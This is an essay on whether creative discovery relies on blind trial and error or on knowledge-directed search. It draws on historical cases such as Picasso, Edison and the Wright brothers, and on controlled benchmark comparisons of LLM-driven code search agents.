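Both sides accept that blindness comes in degrees, but they disagree about what happens when existing expertise runs out. Simonton thinks people must then rely on trial and error. Critics such as Gabora think people's knowledge, and the way their memories connect it, still leads them to a few good possibilities.

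Simonton names two signs of blind variation. People should produce many useless ideas for every useful one, and the order in which ideas come should have little to do with their quality, so that people often return to an idea they had set aside. He writes that the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try. An occasional first-try success wouldn't count against the theory, because he can classify that as a lucky guess.

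A well-informed search can still fail often and show no improvement over time. If only two ideas in a thousand work, an agent that draws uniformly needs 500 tests on average to find one. If its knowledge makes each good idea four times as likely to be drawn as each bad one, it needs about 126. Someone who saw only the 125 or so failures before each success would probably call the search blind, although knowledge had cut the expected number of tests by about three quarters. An agent that draws independently from a very good prior is just as likely to succeed on its first draw as on its fiftieth, so a flat success rate shows that it isn't learning from feedback, but not how much it knew at the start. Steady improvement can also make a blind search look informed, because the best score in a hill climb rises even when every change is random.

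Researchers could test the two views against each other by changing what the proposer knows. They could give the same proposer accurate information about a problem, no information, or false information, and test every proposal before any selection takes place. If variation is undirected, the share of proposals that work should be the same in all three conditions. If knowledge guides it, accurate information should raise the share and false information should lower it.

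Such an experiment is hard to run on people, because each person can encounter a problem for the first time only once. A language model can start from the same prompt a hundred times, and the frequency of each proposal gives an estimate of *p*. The evaluator supplies *u*, and asking the model to forecast each result before the test gives a rough estimate of *v*. These measurements make Simonton's formulas easier to apply to an agent than to the people he devised them for. The log will still omit any alternatives the model discarded before writing anything, and these could include some of Stein and Lipton's hidden chaos.

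## Evidence from the history of discovery

No one can rerun a historical discovery with different information, so supporters and critics of Campbell's theory have argued over notebooks, dated sketches, patents and publication lists. They often use the same cases, and much of their disagreement is about how to code them.

### Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*

Picasso painted *Guernica* after the bombing of the Basque town of that name on April 26, 1937, and left 45 numbered and dated sketches for it. He made the first composition study five days after the bombing (Museo Reina Sofía, *Paris, 1 May 1937*).

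Simonton analyzed Picasso's sketches for the mural in 2007. He reasoned that a painter who could foresee the finished work would move steadily toward it, while one who couldn't would often stray. As Gabora describes the study, he separated the sketches into 79 individual figures and asked people to order them by progress toward the final painting. The judges agreed closely, with a score of 0.85, but in their ordering Picasso's progress was far from steady, with false starts and returns to earlier ideas. For example, one sketch shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder that doesn't appear in the painting.

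The psychologists Robert Weisberg and Richard Hass objected, as did Gabora, that a switch from one part of the mural to another can look like backtracking. Suppose Picasso draws two horses with progress scores of 2 and 4, then two women with scores of 1 and 3. In date order, the scores are 2, 4, 1, 3, which looks like a relapse even though both figures improved. Gabora also doubts that the judges measured progress as Picasso would have. They judged the sketches against a painting that didn't yet exist when he drew them, and their close agreement shows only that they saw the same resemblances. A figure can also improve in itself while fitting the whole composition less well.

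The choice of sketches also matters, because a sample that starts on May 1 leaves out what Picasso had already done for the commission. Before the bombing, he had planned a mural about an artist's studio, and parts of that composition survive in *Guernica*. Weisberg had argued in 2004 that Picasso settled the overall plan early and took its main characters from his earlier work, such as the 1935 etching *Minotauromachy*. Subrata Dasgupta, who contested Simonton's theory in 2011, also stressed the goals and knowledge an artist brings to a work.

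The sketches show that Picasso couldn't foresee the details. He was still turning the bull's body and raising the horse's head after he had laid out the composition on the canvas on May 11. But he made these changes within a plan that had already ruled out most of what he might have painted. This looks like directed search for the plan, followed by much trial and error over its parts.

### Galileo at the telescope

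Simonton's examples of discovery without existing expertise include Galileo's telescopic astronomy and Leeuwenhoek's microscopic biology. In a 2012 study, Simonton searched the biographical record of Galileo's discoveries for signs of foresight and oversight. He concluded that later accounts greatly overstate Galileo's foresight because they dwell on what he got right. Galileo mistook Saturn's rings for two companion bodies, for example, and in 1612 he recorded Neptune as a star. Simonton traced part of Galileo's success to his knowledge of the visual arts, which he had not acquired for astronomy.

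Lawson (2002), in *What Does Galileo's Discovery of Jupiter's Moons Tell Us About the Process*, interprets the most famous of these discoveries as at least three cycles of forming and testing a hypothesis. On January 7, 1610, Galileo saw three small stars in a line with Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west. He took them for fixed stars. Jupiter was moving westward, so the next night all three should have been to its east, but they were to its west. Galileo wondered whether the astronomers were wrong about Jupiter's motion. On January 10 he saw only two stars, both to the east. Jupiter could hardly be moving back and forth, so he concluded that the stars were moving, and soon that they circled Jupiter.

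Simonton and Lawson are mostly describing different stages of the discovery. Nothing Galileo knew suggested that Jupiter had moons, so he could not have aimed the telescope to find them. Once he had seen something odd, he chose each new hypothesis to address the specific failure of the previous one. In Toulmin's terms, variation and selection were coupled. However, Lawson's evidence is Galileo's published report, and an author trying to persuade readers has good reason to leave out hypotheses that led nowhere.

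### Edison's electric light

According to *New Light on Edison's Light* in Invention & Technology, the records of Edison's Menlo Park laboratory fit neither of the two usual accounts of how he developed his lamp. One is that he searched doggedly through thousands of substances for one that would glow without burning up, and the other is that he ran a modern laboratory with a scientific vision of a complete lighting system.

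Edison began work on his electric lamp in the fall of 1878 with platinum wire, which doesn't burn but melts if it gets slightly too hot. He built dozens of regulators to cut off the current before the wire melted, and none of them worked. He had hardly studied earlier lamps. In November his backers persuaded him to hire a physicist, Francis Upton, and the group started reading old patents, rivals' work and the journals of the gas industry.

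They arrived at the key requirement by reasoning. Edison wanted customers to be able to switch each lamp on and off without affecting the others, which meant connecting the lamps in parallel. A lamp's power P is its voltage V times its current I, and large currents need thick and expensive copper wires. He therefore wanted a small current and a high voltage. Since voltage is current times resistance, the lamp's resistance has to be

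R = V/I = V²/P

For a given power, doubling the voltage halves the current but requires four times the resistance. Edison therefore knew he needed a high-resistance filament before he had a material to make one from. Everyone else's systems relied on large currents.

At first this made Edison's task harder. Only long, thin spirals of platinum had enough resistance, and they kept breaking. For most of 1879, only a better vacuum in the bulb helped. In October he turned to carbon, which dozens of inventors had tried and seen burn up. It survived in his new vacuum. On October 22 his assistant Charles Batchelor recorded experiments with a few inches of carbonized cotton thread, which had a resistance of a hundred ohms. According to Invention & Technology, it is not easy to explain why Edison changed direction just then.

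Edison's well-known search through thousands of plant fibers, which led him to bamboo, took place mostly in 1880, after he had a working lamp. He could test a fiber by carbonizing it and timing how long it glowed. His search was closest to trial and error at this stage, when his earlier reasoning had already reduced the problem to finding a better filament.

*Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game*, by Kaufman and Gregoire, summarizes Simonton's study of Edison's patents over his whole career. Edison received 1,093 patents, and the patent office rejected about a third of his applications, which implies that he filed roughly 1,640. Most of the patents led to nothing. He also tried and failed to develop a fuel cell. Simonton adds that Edison ran many projects at once, so he always had another to turn to when one stalled.

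Edison was 32 when his carbon lamp worked, before his attempts at fuel cells. Kaufman and Gregoire reverse the order. They write that he worked on fuel cells in his late thirties and then moved on to projects that led to the light bulb, which makes a better story about learning from failure.

Gabora and Weisberg criticized the patent study. Simonton's *So We Meet Again!* responds to them on how to identify backtracking, how to judge whether an idea was good, and how much of Edison's success came from expertise and ordinary thinking. Patents can't settle these questions because Edison screened ideas in his workshop before trying to patent them. A high failure rate also doesn't mean that he learned nothing between trials. Wills (2019), in *Thomas Edison*, describes him as treating a bug as a puzzle to solve and perhaps as an opening in a new direction. If he did, his failures helped direct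 the search.

### The Wright brothers' airplane

The airplane is the best historical case for directed search. The cognitive scientist Gary Bradshaw argued in 1992 that most of the Wright brothers' rivals searched among whole designs. They built a complete craft, tried to fly it, and changed the number of wings or the position of the tail when it failed. A crash gave them little idea of which part was at fault. The Wrights divided the problem into lift, control and propulsion, and worked on each with a kite, gliders and instruments. They flew successfully in 1903 after building only one kite and three gliders.

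Their response to a failure in 1901 shows the method well. That year's glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had used the standard formula

L = k · V² · A · C

where V is the speed of the air, A the area of the wing, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for the pressure of air. The accepted value of k was 0.005. The Wrights worked out from their own measurements that it should be about 0.0033, which lowers the predicted lift by 34 percent. That still left about half of the remaining prediction unexplained, so the shape of the wing had to be at fault as well. They built a small wind tunnel and tested between one and two hundred model wings in it that fall. The glider they designed from the results flew well in 1902.

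The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, in *Flying bicycles* (2005), attributed the Wright brothers' success to their skill in reasoning with mental models. Wilbur Wright twisted a long cardboard box in his hands and saw that a pair of wings could twist the same way to control roll. The brothers also thought of a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, which let them apply their wing data to it.

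A defender of Campbell could reply that the wind tunnel tests were blind variation, since the Wrights didn't know which wing would do best. Simonton's list of processes that produce blind variations includes systematic searches, analogies and even "ordinary thinking", which Weisberg offers as the alternative to Simonton's theory. In that broad sense of "blind", the Wrights' work isn't evidence against the theory. It is still strong evidence of directed search, because the Wrights used the formula to decide what to measure and the measurements to decide which wings to build.

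### Hits and attempts

Case studies are about people who succeeded, usually spectacularly. Statistics on whole careers can include everyone who kept publishing. The Belgian scholar Adolphe Quetelet noticed nearly two centuries ago that people who produce more also have more successes. Simonton turned this into the equal-odds rule, which holds that a creator's hits H are proportional to total output T:

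H = r · T

If r, the fraction of a person's papers that are hits, is 0.05, someone with 40 papers should have about two hits and someone with 200 should have about ten. In the strict version, r doesn't depend on how much a person produces. In a related version about careers, it doesn't improve with experience either. Simonton's popularity scores for Shakespeare's plays, reported by Kaufman and Gregoire, rise and fall over his career. *Hamlet* scores 100 percent and *Troilus and Cressida*, written soon afterward, scores 23. *Othello*, *King Lear* and *Macbeth* then score between 74 and 83, and *Timon of Athens* scores 3.

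*Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, is the best-known large study of when in their careers scientists produce their most cited work. It followed 2,887 physicists with long careers and measured each paper by its citations over ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. It tended to come fairly early in a career, but only because physicists published more papers then. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the timing of the most cited paper looked much the same. They found the same pattern in other sciences.

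This doesn't mean that all scientists draw from the same lottery. A model in which they did, and differed only in how many papers they wrote, failed to fit the data. Sinatra and colleagues needed a second number, Q, which differs between scientists but stays nearly constant over a career. A paper's citations c are then

c = Q · p

where p is a luck factor drawn from the same distribution for everyone. With equally lucky papers, a scientist with a Q of 3 gets three times the citations of one with a Q of 1. Q might reflect skill in choosing problems, but it might also reflect a famous name or a well-funded laboratory, and the citation counts can't separate these.

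Lu Liu and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best works of artists, film directors and scientists tend to come closer together than they would by pure chance, in a "hot streak" that can start at any point in a career. In 2021 they found that streaks tended to begin when someone had explored a range of topics and then concentrated on one.

The random timing of hits suggests that scientists don't get steadily better at choosing successful projects. It is only weak evidence about whether their search is directed, because a constant chance of success could be 1 percent or 60 percent.

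Simonton now says that the equal-odds rule does not test Campbell's theory. Campbell was writing about single trials in thought, while a paper contains many ideas that its author has already selected. If one scientist considers 1,000 ideas and another considers 100, and each publishes the best 50, their publication lists could look identical, although the first discarded 950 ideas and the second only 50.

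Simonton also admits that he conflated the claim that more attempts bring more hits with the claim that the success rate is constant. Someone with 2 hits in 10 attempts and someone with 10 in 100 fit the first claim but not the second. He credits Boris Forthmann and colleagues with showing in 2021 that the claims are not equivalent. Gabora had already asked why a lack of improvement over a lifetime should support a theory modeled on Darwin's, which explains how organisms become better adapted.

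### Following up surprises

Studying how scientists choose their next experiment requires daily records, and Hans Krebs left such records of his work on how the liver makes urea. In 1931 he and a student, Kurt Henseleit, put slices of liver in solutions of different substances, including ammonia and a series of amino acids, and measured how much urea the slices produced. That November they found that the slices produced urea far faster than expected when given ammonia together with the amino acid ornithine.

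The surprise led them to test similar substances, which did not have the same effect, and to vary the amount of ornithine. A little ornithine produced a large amount of urea, so it could not be supplying the urea's nitrogen. Biochemists already knew that an enzyme in the liver splits another amino acid, arginine, into urea and ornithine. Krebs realized that the liver turns the ornithine back into arginine, completing a cycle, which he published in 1932.

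In 1988, Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon described KEKADA, a computer program meant to capture the strategy. They drew on the historian Frederic Holmes's reconstruction of Krebs's notebooks. The program contained some biochemical knowledge, rules for proposing experiments, and expected ranges for their results. When a result fell outside its expected range, the program switched to investigating it, using rules such as checking related substances and varying the quantities. Given the results of the experiments it proposed, the program reached the ornithine cycle by a path much like Krebs's.

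KEKADA shows that fairly general rules, plus knowledge of the field, are enough to get from the surprising result to its explanation. It can't show that Krebs used those rules, because Kulkarni and Simon already knew the path he had taken when they wrote them. No rule predicted that ornithine was special. Krebs found that out by trying one substance after another, although his choice of amino acids was already well informed.

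The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided the problems of reconstruction by watching scientists at work. In the early 1990s he spent a year with four leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings. In a later analysis, he and his colleagues coded 417 experimental results and found that just over half didn't match the scientists' predictions.

The scientists first blamed the method for almost nine in ten of the unexpected results. They then repeated the experiment or changed its conditions. If the odd result persisted, they became much more willing to revise their theory. When they needed a new explanation, they mostly borrowed it from work on the same organism or a related one. Of 99 analogies Dunbar counted in 16 meetings, only two came from outside biology.

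A surprise rate above one half suggests that experts often can't predict the results of their experiments, but it doesn't show that they choose experiments blindly. A scientist has to make a prediction before a result can be surprising, and these scientists used the surprises to decide what to test next. Their reliance on closely related biology is also hard to reconcile with the idea that new hypotheses come from remote and haphazard associations. Dunbar chose successful laboratories, so less successful ones may handle surprises differently.

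### What the records leave out

Dunbar could hear only the ideas that scientists brought to a meeting, and historians usually have much less evidence. Michael Faraday wrote that even in the most successful cases "not a tenth" of an investigator's suggestions and preliminary conclusions come to anything, and that investigators silently reject many of them after criticizing the ideas themselves. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation (and Selective Retention)*, a set of slides on Simonton's website, quotes this and a similar admission by the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Helmholtz compared himself to a climber who doesn't know the way and often has to turn back. He said his papers described only the easy path he could see from the top.

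When failures are missing from the historical record, discoverers look better guided than they were. The missing failures also make it impossible to determine what proportion of highly blind ideas turn out to be highly creative, which a second set of slides, *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, treats as an empirical question. A historian would need to know about all the blind ideas, including those that nobody wrote down.

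Memory also distorts accounts of discovery. For decades, electric companies celebrated October 21 as the day in 1879 when one of Edison's lamps burned for forty hours, but Invention & Technology found no sign of that lamp in the laboratory's records. Knowing the outcome can similarly distort how people code a search. A coder who knows that carbon worked may naturally treat Edison's year of work on platinum as a detour, even though it gave him the vacuum that carbon needed.

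Historians also write mostly about successes. If the Wrights succeeded because they reasoned well, others who reasoned well should have done better than those who didn't. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, made careful measurements of lift for years, but his full-size airplane fell into the Potomac twice in 1903. One counterexample proves little, but a study of only the Wrights would leave out all such cases.

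Even a complete record may fit both theories. Suppose, for illustration, that backtracking appears in 90 percent of undirected searches and 70 percent of directed ones. A case with backtracking then multiplies the odds in favor of undirected search by 90/70, or about 1.3. It would take ten independent cases of this kind to multiply the odds by about 12. A case without backtracking would multiply the odds in favor of directed search by 30/10, or 3, but only if the historian could be sure that no false starts were missing from the record.

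Simonton accepts that single cases can only illustrate his theory. He proposes collecting a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes and checking whether surplus ideas and backtracking are the norm. Such a sample would be valuable, but it would probably contain too many long and difficult searches, because they leave more records than quick ones. A reason that someone wrote down before the result was known is stronger evidence of direction. Edison's argument for high resistance is good evidence because he had it months before the carbon lamp worked.

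### When each kind of search pays

The cases differ in ways that help explain why some discoverers reasoned more and others tried more. One is the price of a trial. If a trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, undirected search costs c/p on average. Suppose that spending K on understanding the problem multiplies the chance of success by g. The total becomes K + c/(gp), so understanding pays for itself when

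K < (c/p) · (1 − 1/g)

If each trial has a 1 in 100 chance of success, knowledge that quadruples that chance saves an average of 75 trials. Acquiring it is therefore worth up to 75 days of work when a trial takes a day, but only about six hours when a trial takes five minutes.

Trials in early aviation were slow and dangerous. Otto Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot before the Wrights, spent about five hours in the air in five years and died after a crash in 1896. Trying out whole airplanes was therefore a poor strategy. The Wrights could test a wing in minutes with a wind tunnel, and they tested a great many.

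The formula assumes that the knowledge is right. The Wrights began with the accepted value for air pressure, and it misled them until they checked it. Directed search therefore depends on a tested theory, and nobody had one about what Galileo's telescope would reveal near Jupiter. Agreement among experts is a rough guide to whether such a theory exists. Simonton ranks fields by this agreement, from the physical sciences down to the arts, and expects blind variation to play a larger part in fields with less agreement. His main evidence, that scientists and artists differ in personality and upbringing, is quite indirect.

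Undirected search depends more on a reliable test than directed search does. Suppose a test passes every good idea but also 5 percent of bad ones. If 1 idea in 100 is good, only 17 percent of the ideas that pass are good. If knowledge raises the share of good ideas to 4 in 100, the figure rises to 45 percent. Edison could trust his test of plant fibers because a filament either kept glowing or burned out, whereas Picasso had no comparable test for a drawing of a horse.

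Search is also easier when the searcher knows that an answer exists and that there are few candidates. James Watson moved cardboard models around to work out how the four bases of DNA pair up. By Simonton's account, he knew that one of four combinations had to work. Trying them in random order takes 2.5 attempts on average. The chemist Erwin Chargaff had already found that the bases occur in matching amounts, which points straight to the right combination, but Simonton says Watson didn't use this finding. Ignoring it would add about 1.5 attempts on average, and each attempt took moments.

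## Controlled comparisons of search strategies

To compare search strategies fairly, researchers keep the language model, the task and the budget fixed and change how the agent decides what to try next. This measures how much a search strategy adds to what the model learned in training, but not how much the training itself contributes, because every agent in the comparison uses the same model.

### Simple sampling against evolution

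*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether evolutionary search beats much simpler methods. It compared its main evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, a system from Sakana AI similar to AlphaEvolve, with best-of-N sampling and sequential sampling. In sequential sampling, the model writes programs in batches of 20 and starts over after ten batches. For each program after the first batch, it sees three programs from the previous batch with their scores. These are chosen at random from the programs that ran, so the model gets feedback, but the method doesn't favor good programs as parents the way evolutionary search does.

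The first test used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and all used the same prompts, which contained little expert advice. Independent draws matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and sequential sampling did so on six.

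Both counts include two problems on which all three methods reached the same figure. Excluding those ties, ShinkaEvolve beat independent draws on five problems and lost on two, and it beat sequential sampling on three and lost on four. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so three wins and four losses are not evidence of a difference from sequential sampling. The results weakly suggest that seeing earlier programs helps, but not that choosing the parents carefully helps further at this budget. Bias against ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain the results, because the team tuned some of its settings to make it more competitive and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI.

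They repeated the comparison on machine-learning competitions, against the tree-search agent AIDE, and on contests to find good approximate solutions to hard optimization problems.

| Tasks | Budget per task | Rival | Independent draws match or beat it | Sequential sampling matches or beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 | 6 |
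| 10 optimization contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |

Independent draws fell short most clearly in the machine-learning competitions. First drafts almost never ran, because the data had quirks missing from the task description. Gideoni and colleagues had to let both simple methods repair each program until it worked, and independent draws still lost to AIDE eight times out of ten. They suspect that in the optimization contests, ShinkaEvolve wasted part of its small budget by editing files piecemeal, or that working strictly in sequence led it to pursue poor approaches.

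A budget of $20 may also be too small to separate the methods on a hard problem. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Mathematicians had an arrangement of 592 before AlphaEvolve found one of 593. With $20, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work in which a very simple pipeline rivaled AlphaEvolve at proving theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

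In their remaining test, noise affected the results more than the search method did. The task was to design a scaffold that calls a small model up to ten times to answer a question from a mathematics competition. Each method tried dozens of scaffolds on one year's 30 questions, running each question three times, and kept the scaffold with the highest accuracy. On the next year's questions, the accuracy of the winning scaffolds fell by more than 10 points. The accuracy of a baseline without search, which asked the small model five or ten times and took the most common answer, fell by only about 5 points and was higher than that of every scaffold the searches had chosen.

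Noisy scores and a harder test roughly account for the drop. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that about 60 runs per question would bring the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy down to half a point. With three runs it would be about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy, and accuracy is about another 5 points lower on the harder test. When the team tested the finalists again, ten times each, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was as likely to lose to the one from independent draws as to beat it. Independent draws did find a scaffold about as good as a ten-way vote once the most promising candidates had to pass a second, longer test.

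### Restating the problem

Of the gains that Gideoni and colleagues got by reformulating problems, the largest was on a mathematical uncertainty principle, which limits how far a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined. A candidate is a function built from a few standard components, and the search chooses how much of each to include to get the lowest possible bound. Mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and all three methods at $20 reached 0.3521.

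Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more components and rescaled them to keep rounding errors from spoiling the calculation. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. Restating the problem improved the bound about twenty times as much as searching the original version had. Changing a problem could also make results worse. When the team limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514, well short of the 2.636 that good packings reach without the limit.

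If every method reaches the same ceiling, a search that makes better use of its results can't help. Raising the ceiling takes knowledge of the problem, which here came from people. The agents couldn't have made this change because the list of allowed components was part of the evaluator, which they couldn't edit. The most directed step in the process therefore happened outside the search. A single problem is a narrow basis for a general rule, and the $20 results on the sphere problem show that search methods don't always get close to the ceiling.

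Restating a problem can make a sophisticated search unnecessary. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes, which protect information by spreading it over many quantum bits. Each program generated codes of many sizes, so one edit could express a general algebraic pattern. The search kept returning to one simple family that specialists already knew. Of the 154 code descriptions from the first three rounds, 87 belonged to this family, and those 87 described only 12 different codes, all poor at correcting errors. For one size of code, the family has only 5,005 candidates, compared with about 900 billion in the unrestricted space, so a computer can check them all once someone has recognized the pattern.

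The wording of a prompt can also distort comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as placing circles of different sizes and paying attention to the corners. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because the hints were written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Published results often compare systems that used different prompts, so a system can look more efficient than others because its developers gave it more hints.

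### Dense and sparse opportunities

Zou and colleagues compared a wider range of strategies. They ran six agents three times on each of the 18 tasks in FML-bench, for a total of 324 runs of 100 steps each. All six agents used GPT-5.4. They measured improvement on a held-out test as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible scores, so raising accuracy from 50 to 60 percent counted as 0.1. A final program worse than the baseline counted as zero.

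The second version of The AI Scientist, which combines tree search with a journal, averaged 0.193. Karpathy's autoresearch, a plain hill climber in this test, averaged 0.192. AIDE followed with 0.178 and OpenEvolve with 0.151, and the first AI Scientist and AIRA both averaged 0.132. The order of the top two is not meaningful because it depends on one task, making a language model forget certain facts, which uses a different scale and produces scores close to 1. Without that task, the hill climber leads by 0.151 to 0.149.

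Despite the near-tie, the strategies' scores differed widely on individual tasks. On a task about protecting the privacy of training data, the hill climber scored 0.575 and OpenEvolve 0.032. On one about learning from unlabeled images, the hill climber scored 0.003 and the second AI Scientist 0.113. Zou and colleagues explain the pattern by how common improvements are. When opportunities are dense, small edits often raise the score, and a hill climber does well because it wastes no steps. When they are sparse, most edits fail and progress requires a structurally different approach, so a hill climber soon gets stuck at a local optimum.

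To measure density, they converted each version of an agent's code into a point in a mathematical space and calculated

φ = Σ gainₖ / Σ (dₖ / d_max)

The sums run over the steps k at which the program beat the baseline. The gain is the improvement over the baseline, dₖ is the code's distance from the original code, and d_max is the largest such distance in the run. φ is high when small changes to the code produce large gains. Averaging φ over all the agents and splitting the tasks at the median gave nine dense tasks and nine sparse ones.

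| Agent | Mean improvement, dense tasks | Mean improvement, sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climber (autoresearch) | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| Tree search (second AI Scientist) | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Evolutionary search (OpenEvolve) | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| Switching agent (AdaptiveSearch) | 0.345 | 0.071 |

The explanation is plausible, but this is a weak test of it. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks after the runs, using the agents' own results. The formula measures the size of gains as well as how often they occur, so a task where one easy edit helps enormously counts as dense. About three-fifths of the gap between the hill climber and the tree search on sparse tasks comes from one image-recognition task, where scores varied widely between runs.

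The switching agent in the last row, AdaptiveSearch, was their attempt at a better test. It starts as a hill climber. After 50 steps it begins checking its progress, and if the score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it switches permanently to developing up to three branches in turn. Each branch must start from a different mechanism, not just different settings. The agent averaged 0.208 over all 18 tasks, the best result in the study.

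Besides switching, AdaptiveSearch checks in its second phase whether a branch has stayed too close to the original code or scattered in too many directions, and changes its instructions accordingly. One of these checks uses a figure for each task that Zou and colleagues took from the 324 earlier runs. AdaptiveSearch therefore had information about the tasks that the other agents lacked, which may explain part of its 0.015 lead.

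Zou and colleagues also report that agents did better when their exploration was "directionally focused", meaning that successive versions of the code lay along a few lines in the mathematical space. This isn't the same as directed search, because an agent could follow such a line out of habit. The correlation with success was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the rankings.

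The density of helpful edits affects how much directed search gains over undirected search. If only 1 percent of edits help, knowledge that quadruples the chance of success saves 75 steps, as calculated earlier, which is most of this benchmark's budget. If 30 percent help, the same knowledge saves at most two or three steps. A benchmark made up mostly of dense tasks will therefore make undirected search look nearly as good as directed search.

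### Removing the scientific method step by step

The studies above varied how agents choose which program to work on. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) instead varied the reasoning that an agent had to write down. The agent's task was to write a program that finds motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. It had to follow the scientific method. In each round, it wrote a hypothesis, predicted a range for the program's score, changed the code, ran the test, and reconciled the result with the prediction.

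The agent's program distinguished real binding regions from shuffled DNA better than STREME, a standard tool, with a mean score of 0.842 against 0.803 over 132 datasets, and it ran 11 times as fast. These results at first looked like a success for explicit reasoning. Smith then investigated which steps of the method had mattered, registering the design and main outcome in advance.

The experiment eventually covered ten versions of the agent. Some lacked one step, and others lacked the whole scaffold. All used Z.ai's GLM-4.7 model. Each version had ten runs of 15 attempts, and each attempt was given a proxy score based on 15 datasets. For comparison, Smith collected two pools of independent draws from the same model, 114 with the full scaffold's prompt and 88 with the prompt from the version without a scaffold. A single draw averaged 0.764 in the first pool and 0.780 in the second. The best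 of 15 draws averaged about 0.846 in both.

| Version of the agent | Mean score after 15 attempts | Compared with best-of-15 sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | Above both pools |
| Scaffold without reconciliation | 0.854 | Above one pool |
| No scaffold, but keeps records | 0.850 | Above one pool |
| Scaffold without notes on causes | 0.849 | No clear difference |
| No scaffold | 0.846 | No clear difference |
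| Scaffold without predictions | 0.843 | No clear difference |
| Scaffold with a bare score as feedback | 0.832 | Below both pools |
| No scaffold, with a bare score as feedback | 0.811 | Below both pools |
| Scaffold with a compulsory worksheet | 0.807 | Below both pools |
| Full scaffold | 0.794 | Below both pools |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat best-of-15 sampling from the pool without a scaffold. Against the other pool, only the minimal loop clearly won. The full scaffold came last, although a run used about 111 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with about 15 million for 15 independent draws. Most of the extra tokens came from the agent rereading its accumulated files. Explicit reasoning made up only about 2.5 percent of the tokens. Full-scaffold runs also depended heavily on luck at the start, with a correlation of 0.89 between their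 first and best scores.

The minimal loop saw only the problem, the rules of the test, the starting program and its own last attempt. It used about 7 million tokens per run and averaged 0.890 on the proxy score, higher than the best of all 202 independent draws, which scored about 0.869. This advantage disappeared on a held-out benchmark. Smith added the minimal loop in a later amendment and never collected independent draws with the loop's short prompt, so some of its lead may come from a better prompt and not from the loop.

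The study has one author and tests one model on one task, with ten runs per version. With so few runs, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.063 between two versions. The order of the middle rows could easily change in a repeat, so the table can't show whether reconciliation matters less than prediction. The finding that the full scaffold did worse than sampling is much firmer, because the pools of draws are large and the gap is wide. Smith had predicted the opposite, that removing a part could never improve on the full scaffold, and reports the reversal as exploratory.

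In a comparison that Smith doesn't emphasize, the pool of draws with the full scaffold's prompt and the pool without any scaffold had almost the same best-of-15 score. Asking for a hypothesis and a prediction before a first attempt therefore made little difference by itself. The scaffold hurt performance over repeated attempts, as the agent's files grew. Smith suspects that a model that reads a long record of one approach tends to continue with it, which would explain why a loop that keeps only its last attempt did so well.

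### Where guidance helped

Smith's experiment also contains evidence that detailed feedback can improve results. Without the scaffold, an agent that saw detailed results for each dataset reached an average best score of 0.861 by the end of its runs, compared with 0.823 for one that saw only an overall score (95 percent confidence interval for the difference: 0.006 to 0.081). Unlike a single score, detailed results can show an agent which cases its program handles badly. However, an appendix describes the better-performing agent as also receiving only an overall score, which contradicts the main text and leaves some doubt about the comparison.

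With the full scaffold, the effect reversed, and the agent did better with a bare score. The comparison covers one pair of versions with ten runs each, so the difference may be chance. Another possible explanation is that the agent already had too much to read.

Wan and colleagues found a much larger benefit from written reasoning in LoongFlow, the evolutionary system with a planner and a summarizer. They removed one part at a time and ran each version three times on circle packing. The full system scored between 0.994 and 0.998. Without the planner, scores stalled below 0.96, and the average time to the best solution rose from 9.7 to 14.7 hours. Without the summarizer, one run lasted 35 hours without passing 0.95.

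LoongFlow, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve had 24 hours to reach a score of 0.99, all using the same model. LoongFlow succeeded in all three of its runs, OpenEvolve in one of three, and ShinkaEvolve in none. LoongFlow needed about 259 evaluations on average, while OpenEvolve's one success took 783. These counts overstate LoongFlow's advantage, because it checks and repairs its programs before submitting them. All of the programs it submitted were valid, compared with 30 to 49 percent of OpenEvolve's.

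These results conflict with Smith's, and several differences could explain why. LoongFlow plans within a population, so an unproductive plan affects only one branch, whereas Smith's agent pursued a single line of work. LoongFlow's planner also reads only the history of the program it is about to change. But removing a part from a system built around it can do more harm than never having had it, since the remaining parts depend on its output. The developers tested their own system on one problem, with three runs per version.

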